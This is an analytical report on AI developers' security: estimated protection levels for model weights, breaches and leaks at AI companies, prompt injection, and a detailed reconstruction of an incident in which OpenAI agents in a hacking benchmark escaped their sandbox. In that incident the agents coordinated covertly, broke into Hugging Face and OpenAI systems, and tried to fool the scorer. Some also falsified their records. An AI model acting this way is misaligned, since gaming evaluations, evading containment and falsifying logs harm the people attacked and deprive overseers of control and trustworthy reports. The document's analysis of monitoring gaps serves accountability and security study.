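In early 2024, Ladish's "informed guess" was that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. They were also improving quickly. Anthropic's security team, for example, had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen. RAND found the same year that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented its eight priorities. Both assessments describe 2024, but people still quote them as if they were current.

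*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with one SL4 protection, allowing only approved programs to run, and with partial progress on a second, limiting outgoing data, which Anthropic does through its network rather than through hardware. OpenAI seems to have taken similar steps, but less detail is public. The commentary also says that a series of lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026 revealed a low baseline of security, which is hard to reconcile with SL3. One possible explanation is that Anthropic guards its weights much better than its other systems.

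The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes uneven security across the industry, without giving a security level. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

For *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do next. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. Confidential computing came fourth, partnerships between governments and developers sixth, methods for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. RAND had recommended developing such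 hardware two years earlier.

Dan Lahav and two of his co-authors on that agenda work for the testing firm Irregular, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. Nevo is one of the agenda's senior authors, and Lahav also worked on the RAND report. Two others from Irregular contributed to the draft SL5 standard. Agreement among these documents is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among separate groups of experts would be.

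None of these estimates comes from an independent inspection. Anthropic is among the more open developers, yet the section on security controls takes up about two of the more than 100 pages in its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic also removes some details from the public version of its roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. Employees and the board can read the full version. The reason is sensible, but the same secrecy would hide poor security. The audit methods in the July agenda matter because an auditor bound to secrecy could check the details without revealing them.

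### The record on theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. RAND counted at least one and arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The two findings are compatible if "theft" means a break-in, but a developer cannot recall the copies after either a theft or a leak.

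The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that skilled state intruders usually go undetected for years, and many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of never became public. If someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a theft has occurred and that one theft in ten would become public, learning that none has become public should lower their estimate only to about 28%. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected a theft had already happened, but offered no direct evidence.

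Copying a model through its answers is much better documented. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that China-based companies were using distillation against American models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes distillation as collecting a model's outputs and using them to train a different model. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies blamed six companies and named Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets.

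RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, so whether attackers have already succeeded depends partly on whether distillation counts as theft. Distillation doesn't give the attacker the original weights, and sealing the building wouldn't prevent it, because the attacker can pose as a customer. The distillation campaigns confirm that well-funded competitors want these models' capabilities, but they don't rule out that the competitors also have stolen weights, since someone who had stolen one model might still copy others through their answers.

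Anthropic (2026) has proposed a policy framework that counts the unauthorised removal of weights as a "critical safety incident". If governments required developers to report such incidents, an absence of reports would be better evidence than it is now that no weights had been stolen, although undetected thefts would still go unreported.

### Does competition explain the gap?

Ladish, like Nevo, blames competition for developers not being on track to reach SL5. He expects that even if several companies paid for it, others would not, and a state that wanted a frontier model could steal one from those others. The companies that paid would have fallen behind their competitors with little benefit to the public, which makes it harder for any company to justify going first.

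One reply is that the attacker is a state, and states have stolen from organisations that had strong reasons to protect themselves. Ladish himself cites China's theft of plans for the F-35 fighter, partly through less secure contractors, and the theft of 22 million US government personnel records. Neither loss resulted from a race to release products. These cases show that removing commercial pressure would not be enough to prevent theft, though the pressure may still be harmful.

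Another reply is that the technology does not exist, but what was missing in 2024 was mostly development work. RAND says that achieving SL5 "is currently not possible", yet Nevo's team deliberately left out protections that would need new scientific research or whose feasibility was unknown. RAND thought the development work might not happen unless someone asked for it. The draft standard raises a more serious doubt about whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against the strongest states. If nobody can, developers will have to keep each sensitive job at one site.

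A third reply is that no company can protect its weights alone. Gekker and colleagues take this view, and it is convincing for staff vetting, classified intelligence and deterrence. It doesn't apply to a company's internal rules, such as which programs may run near the weights. Governments can't fully solve the problem either. Ladish notes that even the NSA and the FBI have been hacked, and that most of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies.

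Competition is therefore most plausible as an explanation when developers haven't adopted SL4 protections that are available but slow research. The three replies are more convincing for SL5. For SL2 and most of SL3, neither competition nor the attacker's strength is much of an excuse, because the protections are available and delay research very little.

There is little direct evidence that competition caused any particular gap. Ladish no longer worked for a developer when he gave his talk, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* attributes one delay to something other than competition. In May 2026 the company postponed its work on isolated networks to concentrate on general security improvements, which it expected to bring greater benefits. This choice between two security projects may have been right, but the company also decides how many people work on security, and a larger team might have been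 able to do both.

### The four questions at each level

If SL1 or SL2 protections would have stopped a theft, the developer was almost certainly neglectful. Any frontier developer knows about these protections, and they cost little compared with training a model. A developer might have considered one of them and decided against it, which would technically make the failure a trade-off, but a very poor one.

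Developers have known since 2024 at the latest what experts recommend for **SL3**, and Anthropic had several of the main protections in place by May 2025. If a developer lost its weights to a criminal group in late 2026 because it lacked these protections, it could not credibly blame a technical limit. Only its internal documents could show whether this was a trade-off or neglect. A developer that had the protections and still lost its weights would have a better case for blaming technical limits, since RAND says only that SL3 is likely to stop such attackers.

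Falling short of SL4 can reflect either a choice or a technical limit. Developers can already allow only approved programs to run, as Anthropic does. They also know about the danger. Anthropic now names SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, according to the commentator Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A company that leaves out such protections to keep its researchers fast is making a trade-off, and much of the risk falls on other people. But no developer can yet buy chips that fully protect weights during use.

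If attackers stole model weights today using methods that only SL5 protections could have stopped, the theft would be due to a technical limit. The same theft in 2029 may not be, since developers now know which parts of SL5 take years to put in place. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for general security improvements is July 2027. On that timeline, its models could become much more valuable to a foreign state before the improvements are finished.

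The attacker's identity doesn't determine which security level applies, because RAND's attacker classes are cumulative and the most capable state can also use every method available to an amateur. If a foreign intelligence service steals weights through a flaw that the company could have fixed months earlier, the failure is neglect. The method of attack shows which protection was missing, but developers have an obvious reason to emphasise who attacked them.

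No theft of model weights has been confirmed, so there is no direct evidence yet of whether developers would quickly adopt controls after one. Anthropic's work on isolation offers partial evidence. The company finished listing the controls it would need on 30 September 2026 and had begun to put them into use by 19 October. At least some of those controls were evidently available already but had not yet been made a priority.

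## Break-ins, leaks and unfixed flaws at AI companies

Nobody has confirmed a theft of model weights, but AI companies have lost source code, login credentials and details of their research. Most of these losses had causes that are common at software companies, which makes it easier to identify what protection was missing.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and informed the board, but didn't tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024 in an article that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

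Two people familiar with the incident told the newspaper that the executives stayed silent because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because the executives thought the hacker was acting privately, not for another country. The first reason is in line with American breach-notification laws, which mostly concern personal data. The second is weaker, because a private individual can still sell or publish stolen information.

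The public account leaves out how the hacker got in, so people outside OpenAI can't tell which protection was missing. The internal discussions the hacker took are also harder to guard than model weights, because a company can limit who reads each one but can't stop its researchers from talking to one another. OpenAI alone decided to keep quiet about the break-in.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, considered the company's protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient" and wrote a memo about it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he sent the memo to some board members after a major security incident and received a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI fired him several months later, it told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI's spokesperson said his concerns "did not lead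 to his separation". She also disputed his description of the company's security and said OpenAI had dealt with the 2023 intrusion and told the board about it before he joined.

The two sides may be talking about different incidents. Aschenbrenner described one that happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo, when he already worked at OpenAI. If the dates are right, it wasn't the forum intrusion.

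Outsiders can't determine why OpenAI fired him. OpenAI also accused him of sharing a document with sensitive information, which he denies. But the company doesn't dispute that he raised concerns about security, so its leaders had a written warning by early 2024. If a foreign state steals OpenAI's secrets, it will be hard for the company to claim it didn't know about the risk. The warning is less relevant to the later failures described below, most of which didn't involve spies.

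### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included a source map in a release of Claude Code. A source map links the compressed code that customers receive to the readable code that engineers write. This one led to an archive of 513,000 lines of source code that anyone could download without logging in. VentureBeat (2026) reported that the archive contained Anthropic's standing instructions to the model, the code that coordinates several agents and 44 switches for turning features on or off. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the source map within hours, and Anthropic withdrew the release.

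Anthropic called the leak a "release packaging issue caused by human error". The error was one missing line in the list of files to exclude, and nobody reviewed the finished package before it went out. An automatic size check could also have caught the mistake, because the source map was almost 60 megabytes and a release system can reject any package much larger than expected.

It was the second such leak in 13 months, so Anthropic knew about the danger, and either check would have taken very little effort. This is about as clear a case of neglect as outsiders are likely to find. Human error explains the missing line, but not why one missing line was still enough to publish the source code after the earlier leak.

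The damage was limited because the leak didn't include model weights and customers already had the program in compressed form. But competitors could now read how Anthropic builds an agent, and attackers could search the code for flaws more easily. Much of that harm falls on Anthropic, so the company had a good commercial reason to prevent the leak. It still failed to, so externalities can't explain every security failure.

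### Supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack reaches a company through software or services it gets from someone else. Modern programs depend on many free software packages, and an attacker who takes over a popular one can reach everyone who installs its next version.

In March 2026 a group called TeamPCP published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a package that many companies use to send requests to AI models. According to VentureBeat, they were available for about 40 minutes and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The attackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, some of it about Meta's training methods, and Meta suspended its partnership with Mercor.

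A rule against installing any package version less than a day old would have kept out both poisoned versions. Such a rule also delays urgent fixes, but a company can make exceptions for those. Meta couldn't set the rules on Mercor's computers, but it could have demanded this one in the contract or shared less with Mercor.

The attack that reached OpenAI came on 11 May, when a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) published 84 poisoned versions of 42 packages from a project called TanStack within six minutes. It hijacked TanStack's release process, so the packages carried genuine proof of where they came from. The worm got onto two OpenAI employees' devices and took credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI disclosed the breach two days later. It also began replacing the certificates that show its Mac applications are genuine, and gave users until 12 June to update.

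OpenAI had been tightening its systems since an earlier attack through a software package called Axios, but the two infected devices "did not have the updated configurations that would have prevented the download". The infection was therefore not due to a technical limit. Whether OpenAI was too slow depends on when it started the work and why these two devices had not yet been updated. It is normal for an update to take a week to reach every employee, but taking months suggests that nobody had made it a priority.

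VentureBeat concludes that AI companies may be paying for tests of their models more consistently than for tests of their release processes. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures for any company's spending. It also lists a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as one of three "adversary-driven attacks" on AI companies, although security researchers found the flaw and OpenAI fixed it before it became public.

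### The Hacktron break-in

On 25 July 2026, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's internal code repository. *Hacking OpenAI*, published on 13 September, describes how they combined two flaws to do it.

OpenAI's help forum runs on Discourse, another company's product, which used a free library to process uploaded images. One of the flaws was in this library, and it gave the researchers control of the forum's server. The other was in OpenAI's own sign-in system. People could sign in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, and the flaw let whoever controlled the forum get into those people's ChatGPT and Codex accounts. Some were OpenAI employees, and one had connected Codex to the company's internal code.

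The researchers might have been able to reach more, since people also connect services such as Slack and email to these accounts. They stopped after using the employee's Codex account to propose a harmless change to OpenAI's code, which proved they had access without their having to read anything sensitive.

OpenAI fixed its flaw about 14 hours after the first report. Five weeks later, it paid the researchers $6,500 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI said that the programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum and that the award was only for the flaw on its own side.

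The researchers attacked a forum and a sign-in system, and would not have needed to trick a model. *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026) called the break-in "a supply-chain and identity failure" that a competent security programme should have prevented. Much of the news coverage focused on the AI instead. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) connected the break-in to worries that leading language models are vulnerable to cyberattacks.

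Trent is right about the sign-in system. A public forum run by another company is one of the less trusted places where employees log in, so control of it should not give access to their other accounts. OpenAI could evidently fix the mistake within a day. Nothing public suggests that anyone had noticed it before, which points to neglect more than a trade-off.

His criticism about the image library is less fair. The library's developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier, but they hadn't described the change as a security fix, and it never reached the version the forum used. Neither OpenAI nor Discourse had received a warning. Discourse could still have limited the damage by isolating image processing from the rest of the server, as it did within two days of the report.

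OpenAI excluded the forum from its bounty programme, which made an early warning less likely. Such exclusions are reasonable, because a company can't easily invite strangers to attack a supplier's servers. But the company then has to examine the connection between the supplier's system and its own, because honest outsiders won't.

AI did make the attack easier. Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw in the image library but couldn't turn it into a reliable attack on an ordinary Discourse server. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which helped the researchers build one overnight, according to *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026). Companies have long relied on many old flaws taking too much work to exploit. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, warns that AI is making "longstanding security gaps" easier to find and exploit, and urges companies to improve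 their fundamentals, where OpenAI's own sign-in system fell short.

In November OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint", in which researchers from the firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its defences. It also raised its top bounty to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. That maximum is about 26 times the $6,500 Hacktron received, but Hacktron's payment covered only half of one attack. Hale (2026), in *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*, linked the increase to growing worries about attacks by AI. The Hacktron case is a poor example of that problem, because a properly configured sign-in system, which is a traditional defence, would have kept the researchers out of OpenAI's code.

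### Unauthorised use of a restricted model

In 2026 a private Discord group reportedly got access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched it. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it could find zero-days and write working attacks. According to a summary on daily.dev, the group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming pattern and got in through a vendor's systems, apparently with an insider's help.

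*Discord hackers accessed Anthropic Mythos AI by vendor and URL guessing*, a forum post relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says the hackers used the model to build simple websites. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor, but did not confirm the access itself. It said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. The hackers' claim to have reached other unreleased models is also unconfirmed.

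If the reports are accurate, the server lacked a routine check of whether each account had permission to use that model. An address that outsiders don't know is a weak barrier without one. An insider with a valid account could have passed this check, but Anthropic could have limited the number of such accounts and watched them closely on launch day.

The group apparently learned the naming pattern from data taken in a breach at Mercor. If this was the breach in March, the route to Anthropic's most restricted model began with a poisoned package that Anthropic may never have installed. Nobody took the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access. But a developer that gives a dangerous model only to selected partners depends on every partner's security.

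### Flaws that vendors call intended behaviour

Some flaws stay in a product because the vendor doesn't accept that they are flaws. In April 2026 The Register reported cases in which AI vendors had called such behaviour intended. This can be reasonable. A programming agent has to run commands, for example, so running one the user has approved isn't a flaw. The answer is much weaker if the command runs before the user has agreed to anything, as could happen with three of the Claude Code flaws that Anthropic repaired.

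Prompt injection exploits a limit in the design of language models. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable way to separate the two. A web page or an email can therefore contain text that the model follows as an instruction. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) described seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including new kinds of prompt injection and ways to extract users' personal information.

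The Codex flaw looks similar but was much easier to fix. An outsider could choose a name that Codex passed directly to a command line, so a malicious name could run as a command and reveal the user's access token for GitHub, a service that stores code. Programmers have known for decades how to separate commands from data in ordinary software. OpenAI gave the flaw its highest priority and finished fixing it by February 2026, before the researchers published. It can't fix prompt injection the same way, because a language model has no boundary between commands and data to enforce.

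Developers can make prompt injection rarer, but a low success rate still leaves many victims when an attacker targets many users. Alderson cites a 2% success rate over 15 attempts, so an attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 users would succeed against about 20 of them.

A vendor can still limit what a successful injection achieves. An agent that reads messages from strangers, has access to private files and can send data out of the company gives an attacker everything needed to steal those files. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft but makes the agent less useful, so a vendor that keeps them all is trading security for usefulness. Customers bear most of the risk and, as Anderson observed of buyers in general, usually can't judge how large it is.

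In other cases the vendor declines a fix that its competitors already have. In September 2025 the security company FireTail told Google that its Gemini assistant would follow instructions written in characters that people can't see. Google replied that this was a matter of tricking users, not a security bug. ChatGPT and Claude resisted the same trick in FireTail's tests, which suggests that a filter was available and didn't ruin the product. Google may have had reason to think a filter would cause problems in its own products, but it could not claim that the flaw was impossible to fix.

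Older software companies have done the same. For decades Microsoft let Office documents run small programs called macros, which criminals used to spread malicious software. Businesses relied on macros, so Microsoft kept them and added warnings. In 2022 it began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. This had been possible for years, and Microsoft did it when it decided that the harm outweighed the inconvenience.

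### Are AI companies worse than others?

A list of security failures would make almost any industry look bad. A fair comparison would count incidents at AI companies and at other software firms of similar size, age and growth, using the same definition of an incident. No such count seems to exist for frontier developers.

The most frequently cited figure comes from Wiz, a cloud security company. In November 2025 it reported that 65% of the companies on Forbes magazine's AI 50 list had accidentally leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify, such as a password or access key, in code on GitHub. This is good evidence that well-funded AI companies commonly make a basic mistake, which they could prevent by using software to scan code for secrets before publishing it.

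The study can't show that AI companies are worse than others, because Wiz didn't run the same search on a comparison group. It is also weak evidence of how careless each company is. If each programmer independently has a 1% chance of ever leaking a secret, a company with n programmers has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of at least one leak. That is about 10% for 10 programmers, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000. A result of 65% could therefore come from companies where 99 out of 100 programmers never leak a secret.

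The Forbes list also covers only private companies, so it leaves out Google and Meta, and most of the companies on it don't train frontier models. Wiz sells products that find leaked secrets, and Google agreed to buy it in 2025. These interests don't make the number wrong, but they are reasons for someone else to repeat the search with a control group.

Several of the failures above also affected companies outside AI. The Hacktron researchers found the faulty image library in Slack and in GitHub's product for businesses, and Bradbury writes that the bug affected dozens of major online services. The TanStack worm spread to more than 160 packages and to UiPath, which sells office-automation software.

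Organisations with much longer experience of security have had worse breaches. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One, a large bank. Chinese hackers also used Microsoft's systems to attack US government networks, according to the newspaper article that revealed the OpenAI intrusion. These cases show that a breach alone is weak evidence of unusual carelessness, but they don't prove that AI companies are safer, because banks and governments are larger targets with more data to lose.

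OpenAI's silence in 2023 wasn't unusual. Uber, then one of the fastest-growing software companies, lost data on 57 million people in 2016, paid the hackers $100,000 and kept the breach secret for about a year. That was worse, because Uber had a duty to inform the customers and drivers whose data was taken. Newspapers or security researchers also revealed most of the incidents at AI companies. The TanStack attack was the only one OpenAI announced within days, and in that case it needed its users to install an update.

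Comparing frontier developers with other software firms by their known security failures can mislead in either direction. Security researchers and reporters examine frontier developers closely, so these developers' mistakes are more likely to become public than those of an obscure software firm. But frontier developers have had only a few years to accumulate failures, and they keep some of them private.

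The evidence therefore suggests that AI companies have roughly ordinary security problems, although it is too thin to rule out that they are somewhat better or worse than their peers. Ordinary security may not be good enough for them. In the simple version of Gordon and Loeb's model, the breach risk a company should accept is inversely proportional to the square root of the possible loss. If a breach at a frontier developer would do 100 times as much harm as one at an otherwise identical software company, the developer should accept only a tenth of the risk.

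## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face

People carried out the break-ins at AI companies described so far, but OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The models escaped from a test of how well they could hack and, between 11 and 13 July, took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems.

Three detailed accounts cover the incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before the company knew who had attacked it. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR tests AI models, and it worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

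### The test

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a particular known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Besides turning off its hacking filters, OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents can, to find out the most its models could do. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days.

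METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The two models were similar in scale, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI first called the research model a "pre-release model", then said a week later that it had never meant to release it.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them, or 22%. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40%, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, can't be solved with the intended flaw. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent that got it another way still counted as correct.

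Most of the trouble came from the 198 unsolved tasks. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

### The break-in

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and offline, but on 8 July the agents turned their shared service for installing software packages into a message board and a route to the internet. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

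On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software, first to read secrets from its servers and then to run commands on them. In under 13 hours they went from running commands in one place to administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

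OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 "production dataset server workers", took full control of at least one machine, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained production credentials and some internal data. News reports described the workers as 41 servers. However, OpenAI describes at least one of them as a container, and several containers can share a machine, so there may have been fewer than 41 machines.

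Counts of the other victims differ too. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* counts two. OpenAI's July update lists four accounts on four services, two of which the agents only read. One of the accounts they used belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, which says its own platform remained secure.

Another widely quoted figure, 956 stored secrets, comes from a separate attack. On 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, agents broke into OpenAI's own cloud systems and read the secrets, which included credentials for its security monitoring tool. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions the 956 secrets just after the 41 servers, which makes the two attacks look like one. OpenAI says the attack on its own systems did not contribute to the one on Hugging Face.

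OpenAI's first explanation of the motive, given in July, was also incomplete. The company said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of discovering one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But their instructions said they would fail if they used anything other than the specified flaw, and ExploitGym's published paper led them to expect a scorer that would read the record of their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked so they could fool it.

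OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the flags. The attack gained them nothing, which means that hiding the answers better would probably not have prevented it.

### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with help from the AI it uses to sort security alerts. It then tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement.

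On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to discover the attack on its own systems. On 20 July, the two companies found that credentials OpenAI had recovered during its investigation matched ones that Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, about a day after discovering it. But it didn't discover its role until nine days after the first break-in, and it found out because the agents had also attacked OpenAI. Hugging Face might have traced the attack without OpenAI's help, since its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package service.

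OpenAI was slow to stop the agents after its alarm went off. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and took full control of a machine at 15:59. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

### The missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What the agents did | Who at OpenAI knew | What OpenAI did |
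| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Left one another messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw both | Nothing that it has described |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service and scanned the research network | On-call staff, after an alert about the scanning | Let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Incident responders, who found the administrator-level break-in | Rebuilt the service and closed the routes it knew about |
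| 7 July | Began new hacking tests | Leaders of the response, who did not know about the message board | Approved the restart |

The research model was still in training in late May, so it had weeks to practise using the message board and the internet connection. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced this kind of behaviour. On 26 May, agents also used strangers' exposed credentials to create files on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, and it does not say whether the team that saw the forbidden internet access also knew about the credentials.

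The on-call staff who handled the alert of 27 June, a Saturday, deserve some sympathy. ExploitGym agents are supposed to hack, so signs of hacking would not have looked strange, and outsiders don't know how many similar alerts the staff had seen. But the difficulty of recognising the problem without hindsight only partly excuses them, because they did work out that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network, neither of which the test required.

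The restart on 7 July is harder to defend. Responders had found an unauthorised user account and commands that the agents had installed, so they knew the agents had controlled the service. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The first runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

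The leaders of the July response apparently never learned that the agents were sharing discoveries, which on-call staff had worked out eight days earlier. That information would have changed the assessment. Closing a flaw stops each agent that relied on it if the agents work alone, but when they share discoveries, only one of them has to find the next flaw for the others to use it.

OpenAI's documents differ on whether early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The technical report says some "could" have, while the summary published the same day says they "should" have. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further than either document, because an earlier response might not have prevented the breach.

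### What the accounts leave out

OpenAI's technical report lists the agents' actions to the minute but includes little about its staff's decisions. It leaves out why the on-call staff let the test continue, whether the team in late May told anyone, and who approved the restart. Outsiders would need those details to judge whether staff were making a trade-off or being negligent.

The report also omits the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR describes part of the prompt, the instruction to use only the specified flaw.

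METR could not investigate OpenAI's decisions, because OpenAI limited the assessment to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The assessment did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or the attack of 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. METR took no payment, but it admits that some of its decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

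METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read them. METR did not catch Sol lying but could not rule out that it had.

The two August reports seem to conflict about falsified records. OpenAI says the agents tried to falsify their records, but that it saw no attempt affect the logs its graders or monitors use. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI supplied, or about 7%. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the one METR received, but neither organisation says they do. The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, but many of OpenAI's new protections depend on accurate records.

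OpenAI was still investigating after its August report. On 25 September, according to the AI Incident Database, researchers at Parse published their own reconstruction of the agents' activity. OpenAI replied that their findings were consistent with activity it was already looking into.

Outsiders have few ways to demand more information. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but The Next Web notes that the duty applies to models on the market, and OpenAI never put the research model on the market. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. In the United States, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents.

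### A technical limit, a trade-off or neglect?

The table applies the four questions to each main cause.

| Cause | Did a protection exist? | Did OpenAI know of the danger? | What would it have cost? | Did OpenAI adopt it within weeks? | Best explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown flaws in the package service | No | Not of these flaws | No fix to buy | It worked on fixes with the maker | Technical limit |
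| One service shared by all agents | Yes, separating agents or removing the service | Staff did by 27 June | Slower research | Yes, it removed the service | Trade-off at first, later closer to neglect |
| Open routes to the internet | Yes, a short list of permitted destinations | A team did by late May | Less convenient research | Yes, in part | Trade-off |
| No monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Yes, OpenAI used it elsewhere | In general terms | Computing power | Yes | Trade-off or neglect |
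| Continuing after warnings | Yes, stopping the test | Staff had the main facts | A delay | Yes, a rule on when to pause | Neglect, unless someone weighed the risk |
| Training that rewarded exploitation | Only in part | It knew that models cheat | High | Partly | Technical limit and trade-off |
| Impossible tasks with no safe way to give up | Yes, at least in part | The test's developers had warned of such tasks | Probably low | It disabled the test and began new training | Probably neglect |

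Nobody could have patched the July flaws in advance. But by 6 July OpenAI knew that agents had found a way to take over the package service, and one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet weeks before. It was reasonable to expect the agents to find another flaw. OpenAI stopped relying on the service two weeks later, and it could have done so on 6 July.

A list of permitted destinations can also limit the damage from an undiscovered flaw. The first outside page the agents reached on 8 July was a public bug tracker, which a service for installing packages had no obvious need to contact. Blocking all but a few necessary sites would have stopped that visit, but it might not have stopped the whole attack, because the agents could have tried to pass information through the permitted sites.

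Monitoring is the clearest case of a protection that OpenAI had but didn't use. Before the incident, it ran monitors that read models' written reasoning on many training runs and on most of its internal programming work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in early July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has improved them using what it learned from this incident. An alert would have achieved little if staff had reacted as they did on 27 June.

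OpenAI's choices only partly explain the problems in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent exploited a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI knew that models cheat, but it can't inspect every one of millions of training runs by hand. It could have had monitors check whether this behaviour was increasing, though. When OpenAI reviewed the records after the incident, monitors found that it had increased.

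Keeping the unsolved tasks made some sense, because a model that solved one would have shown a new level of ability. It was harder to justify giving persistent agents huge budgets, without teaching them when to stop, for tasks that might be impossible.

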